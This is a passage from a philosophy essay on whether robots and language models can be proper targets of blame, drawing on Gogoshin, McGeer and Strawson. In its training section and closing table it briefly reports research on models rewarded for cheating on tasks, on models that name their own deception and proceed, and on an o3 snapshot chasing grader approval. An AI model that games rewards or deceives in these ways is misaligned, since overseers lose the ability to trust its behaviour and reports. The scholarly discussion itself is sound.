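On the scaffolding view, most of these benefits are secondary functions of blame, and they don't make something a proper target. Altehenger and Menges count many animals as agents in their minimal sense, so their argument implies that the court at Autun had some reason to try the rats. They can reply that the harm to the rats outweighed that reason. But the trial would have been a mistake even if it hadn't harmed the rats, because the court treated them as able to answer a charge. Blaming a car that can't take in a demand involves the same mistake.

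The mistake could also harm people. If passers-by blame the car, its manufacturer may escape criticism. Altehenger and Menges accept that this is sometimes a good reason to blame only the designer or the company, but they think it won't always be decisive, because there may be no blameworthy person or because someone may need support on the spot. Suppose a robot waiter serves white customers before everyone else. A bystander may want to show solidarity straight away, even though no designer is present. But she could do that by saying loudly that this is racist and that the company must answer for it. It isn't clear what blaming the robot would add.

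Gogoshin reaches a more favourable conclusion about robots because she thinks blame mostly conditions people's behaviour. She imagines a man who promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment gives him an unpleasant experience to avoid next time, but that experience isn't what made breaking the promise wrong. If he keeps his next promise, the friend can't see whether he did so for the right reason. In blaming each other, she says, "we are programming one another". A robot that reliably kept moral rules would have all the competence we test for when we hold people responsible. She concludes that it would be a responsible agent, and also a member of the moral community if responsibility is the requirement for joining. She leaves open whether engineers can build such a robot, and whether we should add a further requirement such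 as sentience.

Gogoshin and McGeer would disagree about some machines. If a robot followed every rule perfectly but no complaint could ever affect it, Gogoshin would call it responsible and McGeer wouldn't. If an assistant often let people down but could come to see, through their anger and arguments, what it had owed them, McGeer would have every reason to call it responsible. Gogoshin should presumably deny that it is, because she says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible.

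Gogoshin also suggests that on theories like McGeer's, a robot designed to respond adequately to praise and blame could be fully responsible. She mentions a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which people's negative reactions make bad behaviour less likely. She grants that what counts as an adequate response is unsettled, and that McGeer wants sensitivity to moral reasons and not just better behaviour. This qualification matters because a robot could learn to avoid whatever precedes a frown without being sensitive to moral reasons.

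For cases where nobody can give a satisfactory answer, Gogoshin proposes institutions that take responsibility on behalf of wrongdoers and provide recourse for the people they wrong. She would extend this from human beings to robots. Such an arrangement would at least get you home from hospital, whether or not the assistant was capable of answering you. In another paper, *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin denies that artificial agents threaten anything we ought to care about in our practices of responsibility.

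### Is training a way of addressing a machine?

Strawson complained that the optimists treated moral practices as devices for controlling behaviour. Reinforcement learning fits that description better than any human practice. Developers choose what to reward based on the effects they want, a grader produces a number, and an algorithm adjusts the weights. Nobody resents the model, and the procedure gives it no chance to respond to the grade. The invented documents in the o3 experiment are an even clearer case of control, and resemble the hypnotic drug that McGeer rules out as a substitute for argument. This is not a criticism of the experiment, because researchers have to take the objective stance towards something to find out how it works.

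A machine with this history might still become a proper target of blame, since human moral education also begins with conditioning. Gogoshin points out that parents reward and punish small children well before the children can grasp the moral significance of what they do, and only later start to explain. Strawson thought the rehearsals gradually turned into true performances. If the same can happen with a machine, the way its training started doesn't settle what it can eventually do.

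Some evidence also suggests that the effect of a reward depends on how the model interprets it. Højmark and colleagues cite research in which rewarding models for cheating on their tasks made them misbehave in unrelated situations. Trainers can partly prevent this with "inoculation prompting", in which they tell the model beforehand that the behaviour they are about to reward is acceptable in this setting. The reward is the same, but the added words change what the model learns. This is a little like how people respond to the motive they see behind a punishment. Still, the trainers use the words to steer the result, without demanding anything of the model.

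Training would be much more like address if the trainers told the model what was wrong with its conduct, let it object, took good objections seriously, and relied on its understanding of the criticism to produce the change. Nothing about machines rules this out. But McGeer also requires that the people who blame don't treat the exchange as a replaceable means to better behaviour. However reasonable the conversation sounds, a company is still only using it as a device if it would drop it once a cheaper method gave the same behaviour, as most companies probably would.

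At present, sincere demands on AI systems come mostly from users, whose anger rarely changes a model permanently. Lasting changes come from training, where nobody is making a sincere demand. The scaffolding view requires the sincere demand and the lasting change to occur in the same exchange.

| Condition | Could a machine meet it in principle? | What remains in dispute | Present language models |
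|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises a response as a moral demand | Yes, if understanding the demand is enough | Whether taking in a demand requires conscious feeling | Largely meet it in text |
| Is moved by the demand | Yes, if states that work like desires can amount to caring | Whether such states are real concern | Uncertain; a model can name its own deception and go ahead |
| Becomes more sensitive to reasons in a way that lasts | Yes, with a suitable way of learning | Whether the system learns the reason or only what earns approval | Mostly fail in ordinary use; training has lasting effects, but not clearly the right ones |
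| Cares about an audience in a way that works through reasons | Yes | Whether training by reward can produce this | Doubtful; in the late o3 snapshot, the grader's approval largely replaced the reason |
| Answers, and protests when the blame is unjustified | Yes | Whether an apology without guilt is a real answer | Partly; Gemma was both too stubborn and too easily swayed |
| Stands in a suitable relation to the blamer | Yes, if it persists and remembers | What exactly the blamer is addressing | Mostly fail, because complaints rarely reach whatever acts next |
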